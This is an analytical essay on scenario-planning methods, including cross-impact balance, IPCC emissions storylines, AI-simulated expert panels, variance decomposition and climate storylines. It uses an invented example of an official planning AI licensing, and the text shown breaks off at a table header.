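| Fast | High | Binding | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Slow | Low | None | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Slow | High | None | +2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Fast | Low | Binding | −3 | 0 | +2 | 3 |
| Fast | Low | None | 0 | +3 | +2 | 3 |
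| Slow | High | Binding | −1 | −3 | −2 | 3 |

Only the race and its opposite, a slow and calm world with a treaty, pass the check. No two states in the example are completely incompatible, so a filter that only removes combinations containing an incompatible pair would have kept all eight.

The last column shows how badly each combination fails. Lloyd and Schweizer call this the inconsistency score, and it is the largest amount by which a chosen state scores below the best alternative. Their example is a world with a small population, high incomes and little education. Low education would not be expected to sustain high incomes or a small population, and high incomes would not be expected to keep education low. In the worst mismatch, the assumed state scores −20 and an alternative scores 13, so the inconsistency score is 13 − (−20) = 33.

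### Updating until the combination settles

The same matrix can show where an inconsistent combination would tend to go. Each driver moves to its highest-scoring state, the analyst recalculates the scores for the new combination, and the process repeats:

z′ⱼ = the state l for which θⱼ(l) is highest.

If a driver keeps its current state when the pushes on it are tied, a world with fast progress, low rivalry and no agreement changes in three steps. First, rivalry becomes high and a binding agreement forms. Then progress slows and the agreement ends, while rivalry stays high. Finally, progress becomes fast again, which produces the race (fast progress, high rivalry and no agreement), where no driver changes any more. A combination that stays unchanged in this way is called a fixed point, and the fixed points are exactly the consistent combinations. Four of the eight starting points lead to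 the race and the other four to the slow world with a treaty.

These steps don't correspond to dates, and changing their order can change the outcome. In *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026), only the driver furthest below its best score changes at each step. If this version starts from fast progress, high rivalry and a binding agreement, progress and the agreement are both 1 below their best scores, so either could change first. If the agreement collapses first, the world settles into the race, but if progress slows first, rivalry fades and the agreement survives. A list of consistent combinations doesn't show this fork, which a storyline writer would want to know about.

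Updating can also run in a cycle. Suppose we leave out progress and assume that high rivalry frightens governments into an agreement (+1), low rivalry lets it lapse (−1), a binding agreement reduces rivalry (−1), and having no agreement lets rivalry grow (+1). Starting with high rivalry and no agreement, governments sign, rivalry falls, the agreement lapses, and rivalry returns. None of the four combinations is consistent, so a team that looks only for consistent ones would miss this cycle, even though it is a reasonable story about arms control.

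### One changed judgement

In the three-driver example, high rivalry has a score of −2 for its effect on a binding agreement, meaning that it makes one less likely. An expert might reasonably object that rivals have the most to fear from each other, and that the United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Suppose the expert persuades the team to change the score to 0 and leave the other eleven scores alone.

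The push towards an agreement in the race is now 0 + 1 = +1, so having no agreement no longer scores highest. The race is therefore no longer consistent, and none of the other rejected combinations becomes consistent. Of the official's two contrasting futures, only the comfortable one is left, the slow world with a treaty. Simultaneous updating leads there from all eight starting points.

Even two experts whose scores differ by a single point can disagree about whether the race belongs in the set, because it still passes at −1, on a tie. If the team averages a −2 and a 0, it gets −1 and keeps the race. The number of scenarios therefore depends on how the team handled one argument about rivalry, and readers of the finished scenarios would not guess this.

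Ross has a measure that gives some warning. The consistency margin is the smallest lead that any chosen state has over its best rival:

μ(z) = the minimum over all drivers j of [θⱼ(zⱼ) − the highest θⱼ(l) among the other states l].

Both consistent futures have a margin of 1, and the agreement is the weak point in each, so the official knows which judgements to look at again.

The check therefore narrows uncertainty as well as testing for coherence. It uses uncertain scores to rule out futures, and experts disagree about many of the influences being scored for the same reasons they disagree about the future. A sensible precaution is to run the analysis once for each side of a serious disagreement and keep every future that passes in at least one run. In this example, that would restore the race scenario.

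### The climate panel's storylines

The best-known test of a published set of scenarios concerns climate change. For its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* of 2000, the IPCC wrote four storylines, which six modelling teams turned into 40 scenarios. The storylines came from a grid with two axes, one running from a globalised world to a regional one and the other from conventional economic development to sustainable development. A1 was globalised and conventional, A2 regional and conventional, B1 globalised and sustainable, and B2 regional and sustainable. The scenarios formed six groups because A1 had three versions: one relied heavily on fossil fuels, one used a balance of energy sources, and one, called A1T, mostly avoided fossil fuels. The IPCC presented all 40 scenarios as equally valid.

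The scenario team decided as a group which population, income and energy trends went with each quadrant. In A2, for example, they combined slow economic growth with a large population and continued reliance on cheap fossil fuels. Lloyd and Schweizer object that nobody can reliably keep so many interactions in mind at once, and that a group discussing them tends to follow its most confident members.

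Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, broke four storylines down into separate judgements, scored them with cross-impact balance, and found that the storylines varied widely in internal consistency. In *Energy Fellowship Report*, an account of the work written before its publication, Schweizer explains that some of the scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable or transitional states. She concluded that they were not equally plausible accounts of the long term.

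A1T, the scenario with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, became substantially more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the assumed influence of global environmental policy on clean and efficient energy. It therefore relied on policy more than readers would realise if they took it as a future in which technology solves the problem. She recommended that future scenario sets include energy and emissions policies as explicit drivers.

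The analysis also showed that the IPCC had under-represented highly carbon-intensive futures, with emissions possibly above any in the published set. These futures were perfectly consistent, and they remained so when Schweizer varied the scores. This finding is therefore more robust than the verdict on A1T, which shifted with the scores, but it doesn't show that such futures were likely. Schweizer noted that global emissions had recently been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered, but a few years of data are weak evidence for a scenario that spans a century.

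In a later, larger study that Lloyd and Schweizer describe, Schweizer and Brian O'Neill used 13 factors with three states each, which gives 3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations. The matrix had 13 × 12 = 156 ordered pairs of factors with 3 × 3 = 9 cells each, so it needed 1,404 scores. Experts could score one factor's influence on the other twelve, a total of 108 cells, in about an hour, so scoring every cell once takes about 13 hours of expert time. The experts worked separately, each on the part they knew about.

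Schweizer and O'Neill then examined the 1,000 most consistent combinations. They found that the quality of governance was important to how hard it would be to adapt to climate change, although most of the experts had never included it in their own models. This is a good argument for the method, because no single specialist had to see the whole pattern. A computer can check every combination when there are up to about 10 billion. When there are more, analysts have to sample, as a German study of obesity did with 43 two-state factors, which give 2⁴³, or about 8.8 trillion, combinations.

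### Simulated experts

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) uses a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to do the scoring. The model simulates five experts, in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international setting, who discuss Germany's energy transition up to 2050 and must agree on one answer to every question. The panel settled on 15 drivers with three states each, which gives 14,348,907 combinations (3¹⁵) and 1,890 scores (15 × 14 × 9).

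The panel also rates its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. A program converts each rating into a standard deviation, from 0.2 points for the most confident scores to 1.5 for the least. It then uses these standard deviations to draw a random matrix of scores, adds random shocks, and updates the drivers every five years from 2025 to 2050. Ross and Ross repeated this 10,000 times and measured a combination's robustness by the share of runs in which it stayed consistent after the scores were varied. This directly addresses the problem of the single changed judgement.

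Anyone with the transcripts of such an analysis, which run to more than 250,000 words, can easily check the reasons recorded for a score. Few human workshops leave a record like that. An analyst can also change a judgement or the make-up of the panel and run everything again in days instead of months.

None of this validates the scores. Ross and Ross do not compare the simulated panel's matrix with one from human experts. The confidence ratings come from the same model as the scores, so if it gives a wrong score with high confidence, the simulation will barely vary that score. Lloyd and Schweizer valued cross-impact balance partly because specialists can score influences separately, with no pressure to agree. In the simulated panel, one model supplies all five experts' opinions and has to produce a consensus, so the experts are not independent. Ross and Ross instruct the experts to argue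 and note dissent, and they suggest that different models could play different experts. Using different models would probably help, though models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

The later stages narrow the futures considerably. Ten simulated stakeholders, including industry, trade unions and environmental groups, compare four pathways and choose one. They are told to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, so the result is closer to a desired future than to a sample of what could happen. In the chosen pathway, climate policy tightens in 2045 because of a random draw, though someone who reads only the finished story will naturally look for a more meaningful cause. The draw was possible because the panel had decided that policy could change between periods independently of the matrix.

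Ross and Ross warn that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a coherent story. It may not even be necessary, since they mention that the starting year, 2025, is not in equilibrium, so the panel's description of the world as it was fails the panel's own test. It fails because the test is designed to find states that would persist, and the world is often in the middle of a change. This matters to an official planning for 2030, because the licensing authority might have to work under a combination that could last only three years.

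### Too few futures, and no limit on the risk

*Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2022) argues that the consistency rule is too strict. In an example from Weimer-Jehle's original article, four factors have three states and one has four, which makes 3⁴ × 4 = 324 combinations, but only three are consistent. Salo and colleagues also construct matrices with no consistent combination. In one of these, three factors have influences that rise or fall steadily from one state to the next, as one might expect of real influences, and all 27 combinations are inconsistent.

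Three surviving combinations are not necessarily a problem, since most scenario sets contain only a handful of stories. But the three may resemble one another, and the rule does not ensure that they cover the range of possibilities. When a matrix has no consistent combination, updating with a fixed rule for ties ends in a cycle, because there are finitely many combinations and the process must eventually return to one it has already visited. The cycle may be a useful scenario, as in the arms-control example, or a sign that the experts' scores contradict one another.

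The objection about risk is harder to answer. Salo and colleagues work on problems such as the safety of nuclear waste repositories, where regulators want an estimate that may be too high but must not be too low. An analysis of a few consistent scenarios leaves out the risk in all the others. If each of the 321 rejected combinations in Weimer-Jehle's example had a probability of only 0.1 per cent, their combined probability would be 32.1 per cent. The consistency rule also does not limit how much harm they could do.

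Their alternative is to give each cross-impact a meaning in terms of probability. For two outcomes A and B,

C = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

C is how many times more likely A becomes once B is known to happen, so it is 1 if the two are independent. Suppose the official's advisers put the chance of fast progress at 0.5 and the chance of a binding agreement at 0.2, and think C is between 0.5 and 1.5. The chance of both together is then between 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 and 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. With many such statements, a computer can search all the probability distributions that satisfy them and find the highest risk under any of those distributions. If the statements are true, the actual risk can't be higher than that. Roponen and Salo, in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, have since developed a probabilistic method for exploring possible futures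 more generally.

The drawback is that someone has to supply the probabilities. Salo and colleagues make this easier by accepting ranges, but under deep uncertainty people may not agree even on those. A range wide enough to satisfy every adviser might produce an upper bound high enough to justify almost any precaution.

Salo and colleagues accept that their objection matters less when the stakes are lower or when an organisation mainly wants to learn. They also accept that cross-impact balance need not make a system look safer than it is if analysts deliberately add dangerous scenarios and allow for the ones they have not written. But they object that the method offers no way to tell whether these additions are enough.

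Ross responds to the criticism by treating the matrix as uncertain. Each run draws its scores from a range, so combinations that fail under the central scores can appear under others. Ross also runs pathways under several alternative matrices, each based on a different view of how the world works. This widens the set, but Ross concedes that it provides neither probabilities nor a conservative limit on risk, and describes the method as structured expert judgement on "a thin cross-impact scaffold". If half of the runs in the three-driver example used −2 for the disputed score and half used 0, the race would be consistent in half of them. That 50 per cent would reflect how the analyst had weighted two opinions and would not measure the chance of a race.

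The simplest remedy is to rank combinations by their inconsistency scores, as Schweizer and O'Neill did, instead of accepting only those that score zero. If the official allows a shortfall of 1, the set grows from two futures to four. The additions are a race under a treaty that is coming under strain, and a slow, calm world in which nobody has negotiated one. Both seem worth planning for.

Even the ranked list needs some additions by hand. The future with fast progress, low rivalry and no agreement has a shortfall of 3, among the worst of the eight. But with no international restriction on rapidly advancing AI, a national licensing authority might be one of the few controls in place, and its failure could cause severe harm. That is reason enough for the official to keep this future in the set and note that the combination failed the test.

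## How one driver per storyline loses uncertainty

Once a team knows which combinations are consistent, it still has to explain how each future comes about. A story is easiest to follow if one thing drives it, so a team may give each storyline a single main driver. It can vary the same driver across the whole set and write a story for each of its states, or it can pick a different driver for each storyline, such as a technical breakthrough, a leaked model or secrecy between governments. Both designs tend to leave out futures in which several drivers change together, and these may include some of the worst.

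### One driver across the whole set

Hobbs and colleagues vary the pace of AI progress. They score the AI of 2030 in each of their four scenarios on nine abilities, using an OECD scale where 5 is roughly human level.

| Ability | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
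| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

No score falls from one column to the next, so the nine abilities behave almost like a single variable. This is because Hobbs and colleagues explicitly assume that the abilities will keep roughly their current relative rates of progress. They accept that these relative rates could change, and explore this in eight variants. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but systems stay poor at retaining what they learn, which lowers the scores for memory, social interaction and problem solving by one level each. Six of the variants change one to three scores in this way. The other two, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, only raise scores in the accelerating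 scenario.

The OECD scenarios allow for several causes. Progress could stall because current methods reach a technical limit, investors withdraw, a cautious public slows adoption, or government policy restricts development. A technical stall could also coincide with high investment and broad public acceptance. This should keep a reader from assuming that each pace of progress has a single cause, but the scenarios describe AI in 2030 the same way whichever cause produced the stall. The cause matters for licensing. If regulation stalled AI, the official's authority would join an existing system of controls. If investors withdrew, it might have to deal with failing firms that sell their models to whoever will pay.

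Hobbs and colleagues treat the ownership and governance of AI as influences on how fast it advances. They don't ask how who owns the models might differ between two futures in which AI advances equally fast. That is reasonable in a study of how capable AI may become, and they say their scenarios are not exhaustive. But an official who uses the scenarios to test a licensing law has to supply the missing drivers, and will probably assume today's conditions without noticing.

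### A different driver behind each storyline

A small example shows what can go wrong when each storyline has its own driver. Take the official's three drivers and give each of them two states, +1 and −1:

- C is +1 if AI is highly capable in 2030.
- L is +1 if the most capable models are loose, so that anyone can get them.
- K is +1 if governments keep the results of their safety tests to themselves.

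Suppose that the drivers are independent, that both states of each are equally likely, and that the harm from AI is

Y = C + L + K + 2CL.

The numbers are invented, and a negative value means less harm than average. The term 2CL makes the effect of capability depend on access. More capable AI might mostly help defenders find and fix software weaknesses while only a few firms have the models, but it helps attackers too once anyone can get them.

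| C | L | K | Harm | Drivers switched from −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | none |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | C |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | L |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | K |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 3 | C and L |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | C and K |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | L and K |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 5 | all three |

The eight outcomes run from −3 to 5 and average 0. Their squares add up to 56, so the variance is 56 ÷ 8 = 7.

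A team that starts with every driver at −1 and switches one per storyline writes four scenarios: the starting point, a breakthrough (C), a leak (L) and official secrecy (K). Their harms are −1, −3, −3 and 1. Harms of 3 and 5 never appear, because both need high capability and loose models together. The average harm across the four scenarios is −1.5, so the official would also underestimate how harmful AI is.

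A careful reader might estimate the harm in the missing future by adding up the separate effects. The breakthrough lowers harm by 2, the leak lowers it by 2 and secrecy raises it by 2. Starting from −1, the estimate for a future in which all three happen is −1 − 2 − 2 + 2 = −3. The true figure is 5, so the reader would expect this future to have the best outcome when it actually has the worst.

The starting point also affects what the official learns about capability. Raising C lowers harm by 2 (from −1 to −3) when L and K are at −1, but increases it by 6 (from −1 to 5) when they are at +1. Access alone accounts for this difference, because the effect of raising C is 2 + 4L whatever the value of K. A second team could start with every driver at +1 and switch one off per storyline, which gives harms of 5, −1, −1 and 3. It would advise the official to hold capability back, while the first team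 would advise the opposite. Both teams use the same model of the world and calculate correctly, but they disagree because they started from different defaults, which neither may have thought to mention.

The same default affects the reported harms when a team varies only one driver. A team that varies C reports harms of −1 and −3 if it leaves L and K at −1, but −1 and 5 if it leaves them at +1.

### Between-storyline and within-storyline spread

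A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, measures how much a storyline's main driver explains:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | C]) + E[Var(Y | C)].

E[Y | C] is the average harm once we know C, and Var(Y | C) is the variance that remains. The first term on the right is the *between-storyline spread*, which comes from differences in average harm between storylines. The second is the *within-storyline spread*, averaged over the storylines, which comes from everything that can still vary after the main driver is fixed.

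| Storyline | Possible harms | Average | Variance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is less capable (C = −1) | −3, −1, −1, 1 | −1 | 2 |
| AI is highly capable (C = +1) | −3, −1, 3, 5 | 1 | 10 |

The two averages are −1 and 1, so the between-storyline variance is 1. The within-storyline variance is the average of 2 and 10, which is 6. These add up to the total variance of 7, so C explains one seventh of it. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) describes this fraction as the share of the variance that we could expect to remove by fixing the driver.

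L and K each explain another seventh. The remaining four sevenths come from C and L acting together, so no storyline about a single driver can account for them. Knowing both C and L explains six sevenths, and K explains the rest.

The two storylines also leave very different amounts of uncertainty. In the world with highly capable AI, the variance of harm is 10, more than the 7 we started with. Learning that AI will be highly capable makes harm harder to predict, so this storyline most needs more than one version. But a team that writes one story per state of C gives each storyline only one ending.

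One weakness of this calculation is that it needs probabilities, which people can't agree on under deep uncertainty, and different probabilities would change the share that C explains. The ranges of harm don't depend on the probabilities, as long as every combination is possible. In this example, if AI is highly capable, harm can be anything from −3 to 5, which is the full range of the model. A scenario called "highly capable AI" could therefore end in either the best or the worst outcome, even though the written version will have only one ending.

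### How little of the space the storylines cover

If each driver has two possible states, a team might describe the starting point and then write one storyline per driver, in which only that driver changes. With n drivers, this covers n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible combinations. That is 4 of 8 for three drivers, 6 of 32 for five, and 10 of 512, or just under 2 per cent, for nine. Nine drivers also form 36 pairs, and none of the storylines shows both drivers in a pair changing.

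The number of stories matters less than which combinations of outcomes they cover. The Centre for Future Generations also wrote ten stories from nine yes-or-no questions, but it grouped similar combinations of answers and picked from the groups, so its stories can differ on several questions at once.

Mathematical modellers have the same problem. They use sensitivity analysis to find out which uncertain inputs cause the uncertainty in a result, most often by changing one input at a time and keeping the others fixed. Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) gives a geometric proof that this is inefficient. Saltelli and colleagues restate the proof using a cube with sides 1 unit long. Each side represents the range of one input, and the analyst starts from the centre. Moving one input by half a unit takes the analyst to the middle of a face, never to a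 corner. All the points the analyst can reach this way lie inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube.

In three dimensions that sphere fills about half of the cube. In n dimensions the fraction is

π^(n/2) ÷ (Γ(n/2 + 1) × 2ⁿ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For nine inputs the fraction is 0.0064, and for ten it is 0.0025, or a quarter of one per cent. The analyst doesn't explore even the whole sphere, only the lines that cross at its centre.

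These volumes slightly overstate the problem, because any list of scenarios is a set of points and has no volume. The argument is useful because it shows that the unexplored region includes the corners, where several drivers are extreme at once. An emergency planner would presumably look there first. A scenario team that starts from one corner, as in the example, reaches the neighbouring corners but not the ones further away.

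Changing one driver at a time works if the effects add up, and Saltelli and colleagues make an exception for models proved to be linear. Without the term 2CL, the starting point in the example would have a harm of −3, and each switch would raise it by 2. A reader could add the three increases to −3 and correctly get 3 for the future that nobody wrote. But nobody has shown that the drivers of AI governance work like this. Whether rivalry matters, for instance, may well depend on how capable the systems are.

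Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from a range of disciplines and found many analyses that failed to explore the inputs properly, although better methods had existed for decades. Some of the reasons they give would also apply to scenario teams. Modellers feel comfortable staying near their baseline, and when they change only one input, they know what changed the result. A proper analysis may also produce an inconveniently wide range of results. A client who commissions a cost-benefit study may not want to hear that the project could bring either large losses or large gains, and a minister may not want to hear the same about a licensing law.

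### Drivers that move together

A set of scenarios can vary many drivers and still lose uncertainty if the drivers move together. The Government Office for Science scored its 2026 scenarios on six drivers but sorted them into three trajectories by one driver, capability. The office generally assumes that higher capability leads to more adoption, because people find more uses for reliable systems and trust them more. We can check how far this assumption shaped the set by grouping the scores by trajectory.

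| Driver | Progress slows: Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Progress continues: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Progress takes off: Take-Off | Share of variance between trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 5 | 100% |
| Distribution and model access | 3, 5 | 3, 1 | 2 | 55% |
| Security | 4, 2 | 5, 4 | 1 | 77% |
| Adoption | 1, 3 | 4, 5 | 4 | 73% |
| Labour displacement | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 5 | 60% |
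| Global cooperation | 3, 2 | 5, 1 | 1 | 24% |

The last column gives the share of variance in each row's five scores that lies between trajectories, calculated with the law of total variance. For adoption, the scores average 3.4, and their squared differences from that average add up to 9.2. Differences within trajectories account for 2.5 of this, and the remaining 6.7, or 73 per cent, lies between them. With only five scenarios in three groups, shuffling the adoption scores at random would still give 50 per cent on average, so 73 per cent is not as high as it sounds.

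A simpler test is to compare the scenarios in pairs. Eight pairs have different capability scores, and the more capable world has higher adoption in six, the same in one and lower in one. Average adoption rises from 2 to 4.5 when progress continues instead of slowing, but Take-Off scores only 4, so the assumption only partly determines the set. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score but differ by two points on adoption, so something else also matters. In Open Frontier, businesses can adapt cheap open models to their needs.

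Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5, so the set has no scenario in which AI is at least moderately capable but adoption is low. The office says that high capability and low adoption could coexist if access is heavily constrained, or if legal and cultural barriers hold, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. This gap matters to the official because a strict licensing authority would be one of those barriers. The set deliberately excludes British policy, and therefore the authority itself, but other countries' rules or public distrust could produce a similar world.

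The gap is bigger at the top of the capability scale. Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability of 5, and it also has the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation. In its story, an arms race leads developers to neglect safety. This may be right, but the set includes no scenario in which equally capable systems are secure or governments cooperate over them. A reader could easily conclude that very capable AI is dangerous in itself, even though the set cannot separate the effect of capability from that of the race. Take-Off is also the only scenario on its trajectory, so readers cannot see how outcomes might vary within the office's most extreme storyline.

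No choice of five scenarios could have avoided this completely. Moving from any one scenario to the other four gives only four directions, but there are six drivers, so the scores on at least two drivers must follow from the other four by a fixed formula. Authors can choose which drivers move together and tell their readers, as the Government Office for Science did for capability and adoption. Most readers of scenarios are not told. These figures are not evidence about how AI will develop, because the office's team chose the scores.

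### One cause for each outcome

Storylines can also narrow uncertainty by giving one explanation for an outcome that could come about in several ways. Derbyshire and Wright (2017) argue in *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method* that the standard approach to scenario planning concentrates too much on what Aristotle called the efficient cause, the agent or event that brings about a change. Aristotle also described material, formal and final causes. For a bronze statue, the efficient cause is the sculptor's work, the material cause is the bronze, the formal cause is the shape, and the final cause is the purpose the statue was made for.

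If AI progress stalled, the efficient cause might be a sudden withdrawal of investment. The material causes would include the supply of chips, electricity and data, and the formal causes would include the way the industry is organised, with a few firms paying for most of the research. The final causes are what developers and governments want AI for. A storyline that mentions only the investors implies that new money would restart progress, but it might not if developers had also run out of useful data.

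Derbyshire and Wright turn their broader account of causes into a step-by-step method for building scenarios. In 2014, they had developed an "antifragile" method that was meant to complement scenario planning by omitting causes altogether. Which method suits a team probably depends on whether it wants to influence the future or only withstand it. The official wants to influence it and therefore needs to consider causes.

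In the C, L, K example, three different worlds have a harm of −1, so someone who measured only the harm could not tell them apart. In one, all three drivers are at −1. In another, AI is highly capable and governments keep their tests secret, but a few firms still hold the models. In the third, the models are loose and the tests are secret, but AI is not very capable.

The three worlds differ a great deal in what could happen next. From the world with all drivers at −1, a single change leads to a harm of −3 or 1, and it takes three changes to reach 5. The other two worlds can each reach 5 with one change, if the models leak in the world where AI is already highly capable, or if AI improves in the world where the models have already leaked. A team that explains a harm of −1 with the first world would tell the official that things are calm and likely to remain so. The official would learn more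 from a list of the conditions that keep harm low, any of which could fail.

### Spread within a class of threat

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* offers some early evidence on how much single labels leave out of AI scenarios. It covers four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Planners commonly address these one class at a time. The researchers instead chose three yes-or-no axes for each class and looked for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the axes were whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the relevant AI ability, and whether the AI acts without human approval.

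They then asked which government capabilities, such as containing an AI model already in use, each crisis would require. For each scenario, they counted the capabilities that had no realistic substitute. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, while the biological scenarios needed few. But the number varied about as much within a class of scenarios as between classes.

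If the two parts of the variance are equal, the class of threat explains half of the total, much more than the 1 part in 7 in the invented example. But a government that prepared for one typical cyberattack would still miss half of the variation in what it needs. The researchers conclude that the axes are more informative for planning than the labels. They also compared their scenarios with the British government's five futures for 2030 and found that each scenario could occur in at least two of those futures. So knowing which future had arrived would not determine which crisis to expect, although most of the crises fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

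This is a pilot, and its authors are tentative about the results. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice. They also chose scenarios to be as different as possible within each class, and where several scenarios fitted a combination, they took the more severe one. This would tend to increase the variance within classes, so the finding doesn't show how much real crises would vary, but it does show that scenarios under each label can vary a lot. Someone who writes only one scenario per label will miss that variation.

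Even a large set of scenarios can distort planning if most of them are of one kind. According to the study, 12 of the 15 scenarios that the United States used for national emergency planning were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist threats.

### When it makes sense to fix a driver

The best defence of storylines with a fixed driver comes from climate science. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) defines a storyline as a physically self-consistent account of past or plausible future events. It attaches no probability to the account and concentrates on what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible. One reason for this approach is that climate models disagree about regional weather. If one model moves a storm track north and another moves it south, the average may show hardly any change, which neither model predicts.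 Writing a separate storyline for each preserves both possibilities.

Their example is a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. A cold front brought two days of heavy snow. Then a warm front arrived, along with a narrow band of very moist air that flowed straight into the mountains, and the rain and melting snow caused floods and mudflows. A storyline of a future flood would keep the same wind pattern but place it in a warmer climate, where the air would carry more moisture and produce more rain.

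Much remains uncertain even then. Shepherd and colleagues expect such events to become rarer in autumn and more common in winter. In winter the ground may be frozen, which would send more water into the rivers, but the snow is also likely to be colder and so harder to melt. Fixing the winds lets scientists study these effects separately. The flood still had more than one cause, because it needed snow followed by warm rain. In this respect it is more like the outcome of 5 in the C, L, K example than a storyline about one driver.

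Many decisions need only a conditional answer of this kind. Before Hurricane Sandy, researchers had worked out which parts of New York's subway would flood if various hypothetical storms struck. Officials could use the results without knowing how likely such a storm was. When Sandy approached, the transit authority removed electrical signal equipment from the tunnels most at risk. Shepherd and colleagues think this allowed most of the subway to reopen within a week, when it might otherwise have taken a month. According to *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information*, scientists can use several storylines to ask what an intervention would do across a range of plausible futures, instead of asking what will happen. *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* lists uses of the approach for floods, tropical cyclones, crop failures and droughts.

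Climate storylines can also lose the range of outcomes that remains after scientists fix a driver. Two summers with the same pattern of winds and pressure can differ in temperature, for example because the soil is drier in one of them. But most methods estimate only the average temperature for a given pattern, as Loer, Schillinger and Sippel (2026) point out in *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning*. The more tightly a method fixes the conditions, the less variation is left, and a method that leaves none gives no estimate of its own uncertainty.

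Loer and colleagues trained a neural network on 90 simulations from one climate model. The network takes a pattern of atmospheric circulation and a level of global warming, and generates many possible temperature maps for Europe instead of one. The researchers tested the network on simulations they had kept out of the training. The spread of its maps was about right, because temperatures in those simulations fell below each predicted level about as often as they should have.

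Loer and colleagues applied the method to the European heatwave of August 2003. With the atmospheric circulation held fixed, they estimate that global warming made the heat over a region centred on France about 1.3 °C more intense than in the pre-industrial climate, and temperatures that high 5.7 times as likely. If the same circulation returned in 2053, the heat would be another 2.7 °C more intense. They suggest that the circulation was the main cause of the heatwave and that other conditions amplified it. Earlier research suggests that these included dry soil and exceptional sea temperatures. In tests of the method, the middle estimate for a given circulation often fell short of extreme temperatures, but the full range of generated temperatures included them.

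The estimate relies on a single climate model, and the figures for how much more likely the heat became are quite uncertain because some of the samples behind them contain few or no temperatures that high. Storyline methods of this kind also assume that the same circulation could occur in a colder or warmer climate, and they leave out any effect of warming on the circulation.

Fixing a driver is sound if the conclusion states that condition. In the C, L, K example, greater capability lowers harm by 2 if a few firms hold the models. Without the condition, the statement is wrong half the time. The fixed state also has to be possible in every world under comparison. An official who wants to compare the same treaty under slow and fast AI progress should first check that governments would sign it in both. If another driver changes the effect of the one being studied, scenario writers have to either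 fix it openly or let it vary and report the resulting range. The set also needs storylines for the other states of the fixed driver, or readers cannot see what that driver contributes.

Climate scientists can measure the range of outcomes within a storyline because they can run a climate model a hundred times. Nobody has a comparable model of AI governance, so the official would have to estimate the range using judgment, but even a rough range seems better than a single ending.

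By this standard, the official can use the OECD's four scenarios for some purposes but not others. Suppose the authority has to decide how long its test projects for AI systems should be. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that in 2030 AI could complete, at least half the time, software tasks that take a human expert 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and more than a month if it accelerates. (The 4-hour figure is already out of date, since the Government Office for Science reports about 12 hours as of February 2026.) The right length for the projects depends mainly on the pace of progress, so one driver is nearly enough.

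Whether licensing would work also depends on who holds the models, so the official needs at least two versions of each of the OECD's four scenarios, or at least eight in total.

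## Selecting a few futures without losing the spread

The official needs at least eight scenarios to judge a licensing law, and that is already about as many as most people can keep in mind. In *Energy scenario choices*, Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues cite the old finding that working memory holds about five to nine items, and doubt that even experts can compare many more scenarios than that. The number of possible scenarios is usually far larger. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022) give an example with about a million combinations in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*.

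Someone has to choose which few futures become stories. In 2023 the Government Office for Science let its experts vote on a shortlist. Trutnevyte and colleagues reviewed 12 British energy exercises from 1978 to 2002 and found that the choice of scenarios reflected the debates of the day. The earliest was a 1978 government paper with a single forecast, which supposedly covered "a wide range of possible futures". A 1994 study had 18 scenarios, but they came from crossing three discount rates with six sets of assumptions about fuel prices, demand and environmental concern.

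### Choosing scenarios that are far apart

A team can choose scenarios using only the list of combinations. For each candidate set, it counts the drivers on which each pair of scenarios differs and scores the set by the smallest count, so even one pair of near-duplicates gives the set a low score. It then chooses the set with the highest score.

The earlier example has three drivers: capable AI (C), loose models (L) and secret test results (K). If the official can publish four of the eight combinations, there are 70 possible sets. In the table, + and − stand for +1 and −1, and the harms come from the same invented formula as before.

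| Set | Scenarios (C, L, K) | Harms | Distance of closest pair |
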